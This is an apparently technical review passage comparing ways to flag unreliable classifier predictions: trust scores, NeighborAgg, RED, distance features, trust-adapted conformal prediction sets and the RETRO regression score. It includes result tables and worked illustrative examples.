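The similarities depend on absolute distance, unlike the trust score. The trust score is 2 for distances of 1 and 2, and also for distances of 10 and 20. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.14 for the first pair, but 0.00005 and 0.000000002 for the second. If an input is far from all the training data, every similarity is close to zero and the score depends only on the classifier's probabilities. A confident mistake on such an input can therefore get a high score.

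Unlike the trust score, NeighborAgg has weights to learn, and it needs labelled validation data to learn them. For tables, Xiong and colleagues used 40% of the rows to train the classifier, 10% to fit NeighborAgg and 50% for testing. They suggest K = 5 for tables, which gives 32 weights for a two-class problem. Their 26-class letter data needs about 5,400 weights, but its validation set had only 2,000 rows.

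NeighborAgg learns to predict the true label, not whether the classifier is right. So it is a second classifier, and its score is the probability it gives to the first classifier's answer. If the second classifier is more accurate, the operator may do better to use its predictions instead, as in the earlier test on flower images.

The table gives AUROC in percent for three datasets. LetterRecognition has 16 features of printed letters, Landsat has 36 satellite measurements for six kinds of land, and CardDefault has 23 features for predicting whether a credit-card customer will default.

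| Dataset | Classifier | Confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | logistic regression | 85.28 | 84.67 | 95.75 | 99.08 |
| LetterRecognition | random forest | 93.94 | 94.58 | 90.96 | 96.45 |
| LetterRecognition | neural network | 90.71 | 93.83 | 88.53 | 95.02 |
| Landsat | logistic regression | 88.05 | 87.20 | 91.55 | 93.40 |
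| Landsat | random forest | 90.25 | 89.26 | 88.52 | 91.23 |
| Landsat | neural network | 84.41 | 87.10 | 88.09 | 91.75 |
| CardDefault | logistic regression | 65.19 | 65.22 | 61.61 | 67.60 |
| CardDefault | random forest | 68.89 | 68.68 | 59.68 | 69.27 |
| CardDefault | neural network | 68.99 | 68.46 | 60.20 | 69.69 |

On LetterRecognition, the trust score does 10 points better than confidence for logistic regression but worse for the other two classifiers. The features and the distances are the same in all three rows, and only the predictions differ. Logistic regression can separate letters only with flat boundaries, so it makes many mistakes that a comparison with similar letters can catch. The other two classifiers can learn curved boundaries, so distances add less.

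NeighborAgg has the highest AUROC in every row, but not all of its gain comes from neighbours. For the neural network on LetterRecognition, NeighborAgg gains 4.3 points over confidence, and temperature scaling alone gains 3.1 without using neighbours. The smallest gains may be noise. CardDefault has two classes, so temperature scaling can't change the order of predictions, and the two confidence columns should match apart from ties. They differ by up to 0.5 points, which is more than NeighborAgg's gain for the random forest.

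The best evidence that the two signals complement each other comes from versions of NeighborAgg that use only one of them. Xiong and colleagues fitted one version on the probabilities alone and another on the neighbours alone, for seven tables. The full method beat both in almost every comparison, by up to 8.8 points. The probabilities-only version learns from the same validation labels, so the full method's lead over it must come from the neighbours.

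They also found that NeighborAgg gives more weight to the classifier's probabilities for classes where it gives less weight to neighbours, with a correlation of −0.90 on Landsat. They take this as a sign that the two signals complement each other. This is weak evidence because Landsat has only six classes, and two redundant signals could produce the same pattern, since the fitting could put the weight on either one.

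### A check on 125 tables

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, proposed another combination, RED. A Gaussian process predicts a number for a new input from the numbers recorded for similar inputs, and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. In RED, the number is the outcome (1 for a right prediction, 0 for a wrong one) minus the classifier's confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, this number is −0.9 for a wrong prediction and 0.1 for a right one. If a new input with a confidence of 0.9 resembles several such mistakes, RED might predict −0.4 and lower the input's score from 0.9 to 0.5.

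RED measures similarity as the sum of two terms, one for the input features and one for the class probabilities. It learns a separate scale for each feature, so unlike an ordinary distance, it can give irrelevant features less weight. Far from the training data, the predicted correction is about zero, so the classifier's confidence barely changes. The correction depends on whether the classifier was right about the neighbours, not on which class they belong to. RED therefore can't be fitted if the classifier makes no mistakes on the training and validation data.

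Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other scores, including the trust score, on 125 tables from the UCI repository. They trained a small neural network on each table, using ten random splits, and stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved. Their comparison is an independent check of Jiang and colleagues' claim, based on five tables, that trust scores beat confidence on low- and medium-dimensional data. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 8 and are shown with their spread across tables. Average precision here treats errors as the cases to find, as AUPR-Error does.

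| Score | Mean rank by average precision | Mean rank by AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.39 ± 0.61 | 1.65 ± 0.82 |
| Softmax confidence | 2.93 ± 0.89 | 2.80 ± 1.08 |
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 3.47 ± 1.08 | 3.26 ± 1.28 |
| Trust score | 3.92 ± 2.45 | 3.76 ± 2.31 |

The trust score ranks below softmax confidence on average, so the original claim does not hold for tables in general. It also has the largest spread of all eight scores, as the results for individual tables show (average precision, in percent).

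| Table | Features | Classes | Softmax confidence | Trust score | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken vowels | 11 | 11 | 52.3 | 87.5 | 68.9 |
| Printed letters | 16 | 26 | 46.1 | 78.5 | 49.5 |
| Handwritten digits (Semeion) | 256 | 10 | 52.7 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | 9 | 2 | 53.8 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 4 | 46.2 | 25.6 | 57.1 |
| Nursery applications | 8 | 5 | 44.8 | 7.4 | 58.6 |
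| Titanic survival | 3 | 2 | 31.3 | 20.2 | 31.4 |

The number of classes is a better guide to these results than the number of features, though far from a perfect one. The number of features doesn't explain them, since the trust score does well with 256 features and badly with three. The trust score beats softmax confidence on 11 of the 16 tables with ten or more classes where both have a result, but loses on most of the two-class tables. Many of the tables with ten or more classes involve recognising letters, digits or leaves, where examples of the same class look alike. Many two-class tables involve outcomes such as survival or illness, which the features only partly determine, so a single neighbour's label is partly random and the trust score is noisy.

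Qiu and Miikkulainen ran the trust score with density filtering off, as it is by default in Google's code. Filtering might have helped a little on some tables.

Xiong and colleagues used the same letters dataset but got different results for neural networks. They found an average precision of 32% for the trust score and 40% for confidence, whereas Qiu and Miikkulainen found 79% and 46%. Qiu and Miikkulainen trained on twice as large a share of the rows, scaled every feature to the same spread and used a smaller network. Any of these differences could have favoured the trust score, so the better score depends on the set-up even for the same dataset and kind of classifier.

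RED's own lead is less convincing than its ranks suggest. In each run, Qiu and Miikkulainen fitted it from 20 random starting points and reported the average of the best three, chosen by the same measure they were reporting. Selecting results this way would make even random adjustments to the confidence appear to help. RED is therefore weak evidence for combining signals, though the comparison between the trust score and softmax confidence is unaffected. In average precision, the trust score still clearly beat RED on 16 tables, clearly lost on 53 and showed no clear difference on 44. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest building RED on the trust score instead of the confidence, but did not test this.

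### Image networks

Both groups also tested image classifiers. The table gives average precision for finding errors, in percent. The combined score is NeighborAgg in the first three rows and RED in the others. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Images | Network | Softmax confidence | Trust score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional | 46.71 | 78.53 | 81.02 |
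| FashionMNIST (clothing) | small convolutional | 44.22 | 47.27 | 48.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 54.42 | 63.29 | 65.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 47.09 | 48.76 | 49.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 48.76 | 51.15 | 52.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 71.78 | 72.63 | 73.40 |

The trust score beats softmax confidence in every row, unlike in the 2019 comparison. The two largest gains probably reflect weak baselines. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 90.5% on MNIST, whereas Corbière and colleagues measured 98.5% for a small convolutional network. The ResNet-50 seems to have been a poor CIFAR-10 classifier that probably got around a fifth of the images wrong. A random score's average precision equals the error rate, and a nearly random score based on Mahalanobis distance had an average precision of 23% in the same test.

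For the last three rows, Qiu and Miikkulainen measured distances between logits. They suggest that the trust score did better than in 2019 because the earlier test used features with more dimensions. But the original experiments found little difference between logits and a layer of 512 numbers. On CIFAR-100, the entropy of the softmax probabilities reached 72.95%, slightly above the trust score, so using more of the network's output helped at least as much as using neighbours. The trust score's advantage on CIFAR-10 was small too, and *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (2024) calls its improvement over softmax there negligible.

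Gogulapati found that adding a distance can make error prediction worse. He used a ResNet-18, adapted to the small CIFAR-10 images, that misclassified 7% of the test images. He rescaled each feature and measured the distance to the centre of the predicted class, without comparing it to other classes. He then fitted one logistic regression to predict errors from softmax confidence and entropy, and another that also included the distance. Adding the distance lowered AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%. The table shows how many of the 708 errors were accepted under each score.

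| Share of predictions accepted | Confidence and entropy | With distance added | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 | 48 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 | 157 |
| 80% | 99 | 171 | 269 |
| 90% | 282 | 286 | 461 |

The damage is greatest among the most trusted predictions and almost disappears at 90% coverage. Resampling the test images put the loss in AUROC between 3.5 and 4.9 points for this one training run.

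Adding distance did more harm when labelled data was limited. Gogulapati used a separate set of labelled images to choose cut-offs that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with a statistical guarantee. With 250 images, the system could accept 71% of the test images using confidence and entropy, but no cut-off met the requirement once distance was added. With 1,000 images, it could accept 85% without distance and 81% with it.

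Gogulapati offers three explanations as untested hypotheses. The first is the redundancy mentioned earlier, which he bases on the rank correlation of about 0.39 between distance and confidence. The second is that the logistic regression may have combined the signals badly, because it fits error probabilities instead of optimising the ranking. The third is that this distance may be a weak signal. He did not test the trust score.

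The correlation can't settle whether distance is redundant, because it doesn't show whether distance predicts errors among equally confident predictions. The regression can't settle it either, because its inputs barely distinguish very confident predictions from one another. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 imply error rates of 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. But the standard deviation of the confidences was 0.074, so after rescaling, these two values are only 0.13 standard deviations apart. Entropy separates such predictions a little more, but a modest difference in distance can still reverse their order. Using the logarithm of the odds, which is 4.6 for the first confidence and 9.2 for the second, would keep them well apart. The experiment therefore shows only that this combination failed, and distances may still add information.

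The case for combining the two signals is strongest for tabular data where similar examples usually share a class and the classifier is too simple to use that similarity. It is much weaker for accurate image networks, which fits the trust score's shrinking advantage on Digits as the network improved. A user with labelled validation data can test whether combining them helps by fitting one error predictor on the class probabilities and another on the probabilities and the trust score, then comparing how well each ranks new examples by likelihood of error. Comparing the trust score directly with confidence isn't enough, because the worse of the two may still catch errors that the better one misses.

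## Prediction sets that adapt to the trust score

A classifier can also handle an unreliable prediction by returning several labels instead of one. Conformal prediction, the family of methods in which Proedrou and colleagues used an early distance ratio, builds such a set with a cut-off chosen on held-out examples. Suppose a user has 99 held-out images and scores each one by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the true class. If the set should contain the true class 90% of the time, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. The set for a new image then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 give one label, while 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 give two. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its true class's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The set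 therefore contains the true class 90% of the time, however inaccurate the classifier is.

### What an average guarantee can hide

The 90% is an average over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement. The set must contain the truth 90% of the time for each kind of input, or ideally for each single input.

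Coverage is likely to fail on confident mistakes. With the cut-off above, any image with a confidence over 85% gets a one-label set, because the probabilities of the other classes add up to less than 0.15. If the classifier is wrong about such an image, the set doesn't contain the true label. The table divides 1,000 invented images by confidence and trust score.

| Confidence | Trust score | Images | Truth in the set | Coverage |
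|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 85% | above 1 | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| above 85% | below 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 85% or less | any | 200 | 185 | 92.5% |

Coverage is exactly 90% overall and 89% among the confident images, so a user who checked coverage only by confidence would find almost nothing wrong. Checking it by trust score reveals the 100 images whose prediction sets omit the true label half the time.

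### Why no method can cover every input

A guarantee of 90% coverage at every input would be better, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by adding a rare exception to the data. They change the source of the data so that one example in a million is a chosen input x with a chosen label y, which can be any label, however absurd. If x almost never occurs otherwise, y is almost always the correct label when x appears, so a method with the guarantee must include y in its prediction set for x at least 90% of the time.

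With 1,000 training examples, the chance that the exception shows up among them is at most 0.1%. The changed source therefore gives the method almost the same data as the original one, so the method must include y at least 89.9% of the time under the original source too. Making the exception rarer raises this minimum to 90%. The same argument applies to every label, so with 1,000 classes the average set would have at least 900 labels. A method that ignores the data and returns all the labels 90% of the time, and none otherwise, does just as well.

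A weaker guarantee doesn't help much if the groups can still be arbitrary. Suppose the 90% coverage must hold for every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. Ordinary conformal prediction run at 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. But the resulting sets are very large, and for numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues show that no method with this guarantee can make them much smaller.

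Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups chosen in advance. The user can set a separate cut-off for each group from the held-out examples in it, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that 90% coverage then holds within every group. But each group needs enough examples. With fewer than nine, the only cut-off that guarantees 90% coverage is one that includes every label. In practice, the user therefore has to find a few quantities that identify where coverage fails.

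### Confidence, rank and trust

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa propose two such quantities in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. They start from the classifier's confidence and the rank of the true class, which is its position when the classifier lists the classes from most to least probable. A set of the classifier's top three labels misses the true class exactly when its rank is four or more. High confidence produces small sets, so the worst case is high confidence with the true class far down the list.

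The rank of the true class is unknown for a new input because the true class itself is unknown. Kaur and colleagues use the trust score instead. They argue that it reflects how far the classifier departs from the Bayes-optimal one. If the Bayes-optimal classifier rarely errs and the prediction disagrees with it, the true class is probably not the one ranked first.

Calibrated confidence reveals ambiguous inputs, such as the hundred identical scans in the earlier example, which can still have high trust scores. The trust score is useful when the classifier is confident but the neighbouring examples belong to another class.

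The trust score is a weaker guide to how far down the classifier's ranking the true class lies. A score of 0.5 suggests that the predicted class is wrong, but the true class could be ranked second or 200th, so a prediction set that adds labels in ranked order could need two labels or 200 to include it.

### A cut-off that varies

The method has four steps:

1. For each held-out example, record the classifier's confidence and compute the trust score of its prediction.
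2. Compute a conformity score for the true class, such as 1 minus its probability.
3. Fit a cut-off that is a polynomial of degree 5 in confidence and trust, so that about 90% of the scores fall below it.
4. For a new input, work out the cut-off from its confidence and trust score, and return every label whose conformity score is no higher.

Kaur and colleagues measure the distances in the classifier's penultimate layer and, as in the original image experiments, skip density filtering. The trust score affects only the cut-off, and the classifier's probabilities still determine the order in which labels enter the set. Proedrou and colleagues instead used their ratio to order the labels.

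The fitting builds on Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. The penalty for an example is 0.9 times its score's distance from the cut-off if the score lies above, and 0.1 times the distance if it lies below. Raising a constant cut-off slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.9 times the increase for each example above it and adds 0.1 times the increase for each example below. The total is therefore smallest at the 90% cut-off, where nine times as many examples lie below as above.

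When the cut-off is a weighted sum of functions f(x), the same balance holds for each function separately. Changing the weight on f moves the cut-off at each input by an amount proportional to f(x), so at the best fit

Σ f(x_i) · (c_i − 0.9) ≈ 0,

where c_i is 1 if example i is covered and 0 if it isn't. To carry this over to a new input, Gibbs and colleagues include it in the fit. They try each possible label in turn, add the input with that label's score to the held-out examples, refit the cut-off and keep the label if its score is low enough. The new example then gets the same treatment as the others, and the balance holds for it on average. A randomised version gives exactly 90%, and the plain version gives at least 90% for groups, with a small surplus.

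### Which guarantee survives

The guarantee depends on which functions go into the cut-off. A constant function gives the usual 90% coverage on average. A function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives 90% coverage within that group. Using confidence as a function gives 90% coverage when inputs are weighted in proportion to their confidence. A polynomial in confidence and trust guarantees 90% coverage under many such weightings, but not at each combination of confidence and trust.

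Kaur and colleagues also state a guarantee for bands of confidence and bands of trust. Its cut-off adds a term for the confidence band to a term for the trust band, with no term for their combination. The theorem of Gibbs and colleagues therefore seems to guarantee coverage within each band, but not within each combination of bands. The next table uses another 1,000 invented inputs to show how much coverage can still vary across the combinations.

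| | High trust | Low trust | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 390 of 400 covered | 60 of 100 covered | 90% |
| Low confidence | 60 of 100 covered | 390 of 400 covered | 90% |
| Together | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Every row and column meets the target, but coverage is 60% for confident predictions with low trust, the group the method is meant to protect. Real data may not look like this, and a fitted cut-off may do much better. A user who wants the guarantee for that group can give the group its own function or cut-off.

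This requires more held-out data. With 10,000 held-out examples, and confidence and trust each split into ten bands that contain a tenth of the inputs, the bound of Gibbs and colleagues limits the surplus coverage in each band to less than 2 percentage points. Crossing the bands gives 100 groups with an average of 100 examples each. But confident predictions usually have high trust scores, so the group with the highest confidence and lowest trust might have only a handful of examples.

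### The image experiments

Kaur and colleagues tested the method on several image datasets, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Fitzpatrick 17k, which contains photographs of skin conditions labelled by skin type. They measured coverage within classes, demographic groups and other subgroups, and found that it was generally closer to the target than with standard conformal prediction. The method doesn't use skin type, so any improvement across skin types must come from using confidence and trust to identify images whose standard prediction sets miss the correct class. Working without group labels is the method's most useful property, because users can't set separate cut-offs for groups that nobody recorded.

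Besides the softmax probability, they used two other conformity scores. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the one in question, and a variant (RAPS) also penalises labels far down the list.

The improvement can require much larger sets. On ImageNet, the average set grew about fivefold, from 4.32 labels to 22.36. Some growth is unavoidable. In the first table, the 700 confident images with high trust already have one-label sets, which can shrink only by becoming empty, so they can't offset the labels added to other images. The average also gives little indication of which images get the long lists. If the 18 extra labels per image all went to 5% of the images, each of those would get about 360 more. An operator would learn nothing from such a list except to look at the image, so a simple referral would work as well.

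The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the trust score, because Kaur and colleagues don't report a comparison between a cut-off fitted on confidence alone and one fitted on both confidence and the trust score. Their closest comparison replaces the trust score with principal components of the image features. This tests the trust score against another summary of the features, but not whether confidence alone would work as well.

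They measured how strongly the trust score correlates with the true class's rank. They warn that the method may not improve on standard conformal prediction on data where the score is a poor proxy for that rank.

### Measuring uneven coverage

The usual measure of uneven coverage is the coverage gap, the average distance between each group's coverage and the 90% target. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) count the paper by Kaur and colleagues among those that use the coverage gap, and they find two weaknesses in the measure.

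Small groups produce a gap even when true coverage is perfect. In a group of 50 images with a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage is off by more than 3 percentage points on average, by chance alone. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and fewer remain for testing if some are used to fit the cut-off. Two methods tested on the same images are subject to the same chance error, so the better one can still have a smaller gap, but neither gap can get close to zero.

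The measure can also miss real failures if the groups are badly chosen. Braun and colleagues simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how hard the outcome was to predict. They clustered 1,500 test points into groups and compared constant-width intervals with ideal intervals that had 90% coverage everywhere. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for the constant-width intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, although the true coverage of the constant-width intervals was off by 9.8 points on average.

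This second problem is less serious for classes and skin types, which are meaningful groups whether or not they reveal every failure. For unknown groups, Braun and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict from the input whether the set will contain the true answer. If it predicts better than a constant guess of 90%, coverage is uneven. In their version of this test, the constant intervals were 9.1 points off and the ideal ones were off by about zero. Running the test on the sets of Kaur and colleagues would show whether any misses are still predictable after accounting for confidence and trust.

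### A rough grouping may be enough

Using the trust score to adapt prediction sets is easier than using it to find errors. Every wrong prediction that scores above a right one makes a ranking worse, but a cut-off for a group of inputs doesn't depend on their order within the group. Among the 800 confident images in the first table, whether the trust score is above or below 1 separates right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 76%. That would be poor compared with softmax confidence on most of the image datasets covered so far, yet the same signal splits the images into a group with 95% coverage and a group with 50%.

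The scale and direction of the score don't matter much either, because the cut-off is fitted on held-out examples. If low scores marked the easy images in some dataset, images with high scores would get the larger sets instead. If the trust score were pure noise, the fitted cut-off would hardly depend on it, given enough held-out data. The sets would then resemble those of a method that uses confidence alone, and the average guarantee would still hold. An operator who uses a noisy trust score to decide which cases to refer has no such protection.

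The trust score must still distinguish between inputs to which the classifier assigns the same confidence, as it must when a user combines the score with confidence directly to find errors. The held-out examples must also resemble future inputs, as with any cut-off chosen on validation data.

### When the answer is a number

The trust score needs a rival class, so it doesn't apply directly to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a shop's sales. de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, proposed a replacement called RETRO. It finds the K training examples nearest to the new input and computes two quantities: d₁, the average distance to those neighbours, and d₂, the gap between the model's prediction and the neighbours' average true value. The score is

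R = −(β · d₁ + (1 − β) · d₂),

with β = 0.5 by default. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0.

Like the ratio, the gap d₂ measures whether the prediction fits the neighbours. The distance d₁ is the absolute distance that the ratio discards, so an input far from all the training data gets a low score instead of one near the middle. But because the score adds the two terms, inputs with different problems can get the same score. An unfamiliar input with d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 0.1 scores −1.55, and so does an input with d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 2.7, whose prediction conflicts with its neighbours. The two terms also have different units, so the balance between them depends on how the user scales the data.

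RETRO also removes the 10% of training examples on which the model makes its largest errors, so that the neighbours come from regions the model has learned well. Density filtering, by contrast, does not use the model. For data with more than 15 features, de Bie and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the target and measure distances between the ten-number outputs of its penultimate layer. This worked better than principal component analysis or an autoencoder, perhaps because the network keeps the information that is useful for predicting the target.

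RETRO was tested on 13 datasets with nine models each. The score correlated negatively with the size of the error in all 117 cases, as it should, with an average correlation of −0.56. The correlation was weaker for decision trees and random forests, averaging between −0.39 and −0.47. These models predict only values based on the training targets, so their predictions are seldom far from the neighbours' values and d₂ stays small.

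The number of features had no clear effect. But only two datasets had more than 13 features, and RETRO compressed both to ten numbers, so this is little evidence about distances in many dimensions.

The tests also favour large, obvious failures. De Bie and colleagues set up every case so that the model would fail, either because the test data differed from the training data or because the model fitted the training data too closely or too loosely. They didn't test a well-fitted model making ordinary errors on familiar data. The best results came from an overfitted Gaussian process, with correlations of −0.999 or stronger on seven datasets. Such a model can make predictions far outside the normal range. The distance from such a prediction to the true value is almost equal to its distance from the neighbours' average, so a near-perfect correlation is easy to get. De Bie and colleagues don't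 compare RETRO with other estimates of error, such as the Gaussian process's own uncertainty.

Unlike the 2018 experiments, theirs included people. They showed plots of a prediction beside its nearest neighbours, without the score, to 41 data scientists and analysts at a retailer. Between 68% and 83% correctly explained why a single prediction was or wasn't trustworthy. When asked which of two predictions was more trustworthy, between 93% and 98% picked the one with the higher RETRO score, which counted as the right answer regardless of which had the smaller error. The study therefore shows that people can read the plots, but not whether the plots help them catch mistakes. Only 34% agreed that the plot gave them all the information they needed to judge a prediction.
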